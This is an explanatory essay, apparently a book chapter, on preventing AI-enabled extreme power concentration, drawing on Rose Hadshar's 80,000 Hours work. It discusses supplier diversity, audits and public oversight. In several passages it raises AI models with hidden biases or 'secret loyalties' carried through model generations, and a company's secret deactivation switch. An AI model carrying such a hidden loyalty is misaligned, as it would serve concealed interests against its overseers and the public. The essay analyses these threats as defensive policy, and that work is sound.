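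Buying from several suppliers protects a government against both plots and mistakes. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of delivering systems with a dangerous hidden bias. A government with one supplier has a 10% chance of depending entirely on biased systems. With three suppliers, the chance that all are biased is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The chance that at least one is biased rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, but any unbiased systems can help expose the biased ones. This works only if the suppliers are independent and don't all build on the same underlying model.

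Governments can also use taxes and public ownership to spread the gains from AI, though these measures spread money more reliably than control. A public fund that holds non-voting shares in a company can pay every citizen an income without further constraining the company's directors. Voting shares would give the public some control, but the officials who cast the votes would need oversight too. 80,000 Hours suggests dispersing physical infrastructure by building data centres in democracies outside the United States.

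Size thresholds, such as those in Europe's rules for gatekeepers, apply to a company however it grew. Improving public information doesn't require accusing anyone of planning it either. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar suggested AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts. She also wants legislators, courts and investigative journalists to have excellent AI systems, so that they, and not only the executive branch, can keep up.

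Measures like these also deter planned takeovers, since people may not think of seizing power until they see an opening. A general who commands every military AI system might be tempted to use them against the government. The temptation would be much weaker if the general commanded only a third of them and other suppliers' systems monitored their use. Such measures are also harder for one leader to undo. A chief executive can cancel an internal audit, but can't easily take back a model that other organisations already run on their own computers.

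Dispersing power also carries risks. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a sole developer would have no competitive reason to skimp on safety, and that home-made biological weapons would be less of a threat if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. It responds that regulation and technical work could reduce those dangers too, and that a struggle to become the sole developer might itself be very dangerous.

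### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Treating drift as a plot can create plotters. 80,000 Hours warns that if everyone thinks everyone else is trying to consolidate power, some may try to seize it first. Imagine an executive who has no wish to rule. She values the present division of power at 10, life under a competitor at 0 and a risky attempt to seize power herself at 4. If she thinks there is a probability p that a competitor will take over, holding back is worth 10(1 − p) to her. She does better to strike first once

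10(1 − p) < 4

which means once p is above 60%. Accusations that raise her estimate from 30% to 70% could turn her into a plotter, even if they are all false.

People are prone to this mistake. Wolff observes in *What Is Structural Injustice?* that people tend to blame their own misfortunes on structural factors and other people's misfortunes on how those people behave. Rival laboratories could easily do something similar. Each knows it is buying chips because it fears falling behind, but may suspect the others are buying them to dominate.

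Accusations can also alienate people whose help reformers need. Young found that people who feel blamed look for excuses or for someone else to blame. Hadshar first wrote her 80,000 Hours profile about AI-enabled coups, then changed the subject to extreme power concentration. She had come to care more about other routes to power, and she also thought a duller title would be less likely to start a political fight.

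The opposite mistake, treating a plot as unplanned drift, wastes time in which people could stop it, because reforms to taxes or market structure take years. If a company builds a new generation of AI every six months, a secret loyalty could pass through six generations during a three-year debate, and some of them may be running government systems by the end. Investigators who assume nobody is hiding anything also have little reason to secure the training records before someone deletes them.

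Routine checks partly avoid this dilemma. If every laboratory must undergo the same audits and keep the same records, officials can look for a plot without accusing anyone. 80,000 Hours adds that a power-seeking person would find it harder to exploit an audit than a detailed published study of how to seize power.

Whether or not anyone planned the concentration of power, government oversight may move that power without reducing it. Suppose a new oversight law cuts the chance of a takeover by a company from 10% to 4%, but raises the chance of a takeover by officials from 5% to 11%. The total is still 15%. Even audits can have this effect. Hadshar imagines a well-intentioned company that secretly builds in a way to deactivate its systems if the government tries to seize power with them. An audit that removed every secret loyalty would remove that check too. It would be a strange check to rely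 on, though, because the public would have to trust a power it knew nothing about.

Hadshar doesn't think there is a reliable answer to whether companies or governments deserve more trust. Forethought tries to avoid the choice by dividing oversight among legislators from all the major parties, the courts and perhaps allied countries. Qureshi reports that Hadshar is also sceptical of a single national AI project, and generally wary of an international body that combines all AI development. She and the philosopher William MacAskill are more enthusiastic about an international body that would hire several competing developers, a model based on the international satellite organisation Intelsat.

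### Hadshar's priorities

Hadshar would prioritize measures that help people understand what is happening over measures aimed specifically at power grabs or economic concentration. In her 80,000 Hours interview, she explained that helping people understand works against several routes to extreme power, and against other problems with AI. This is compatible with her view that deliberate power-seeking is the more worrying case, because plotters also benefit when nobody can tell what they are doing.

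Her other reason is that a power grab may come at the end of a long, messy process, carried out by some new organisation of people and AI systems that nobody can picture yet. Plans to protect the present US government from a coup might then be useless. Earlier problems are easier to foresee, and only people alive now can prepare for them. People who face the later problems will have much better AI to help them.

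She is tentative about this ranking. She says the field is still confused about its basic concepts, and she is more confident about general aims than about particular measures. Tools that help citizens coordinate could also help conspirators. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration through AI, and of one public grant programme, worth $4 million.

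Existing campaigns against monopoly and inequality involve far more people, and Hadshar considers their work relevant. But she doubts that antitrust lawyers will check models for hidden loyalties or design AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Some of these narrower measures may deserve funding now, even if she is right to rank them lower, because nobody else is likely to develop them.

Hadshar's preferred measures also have a weakness. Information doesn't restrain anyone unless the people who have it can act on it. A voter who learns that a company has captured its regulator can still vote, and a worker can still strike, but both would lose much of their leverage in the economy she fears. Better information is therefore most useful before AI has replaced most workers.
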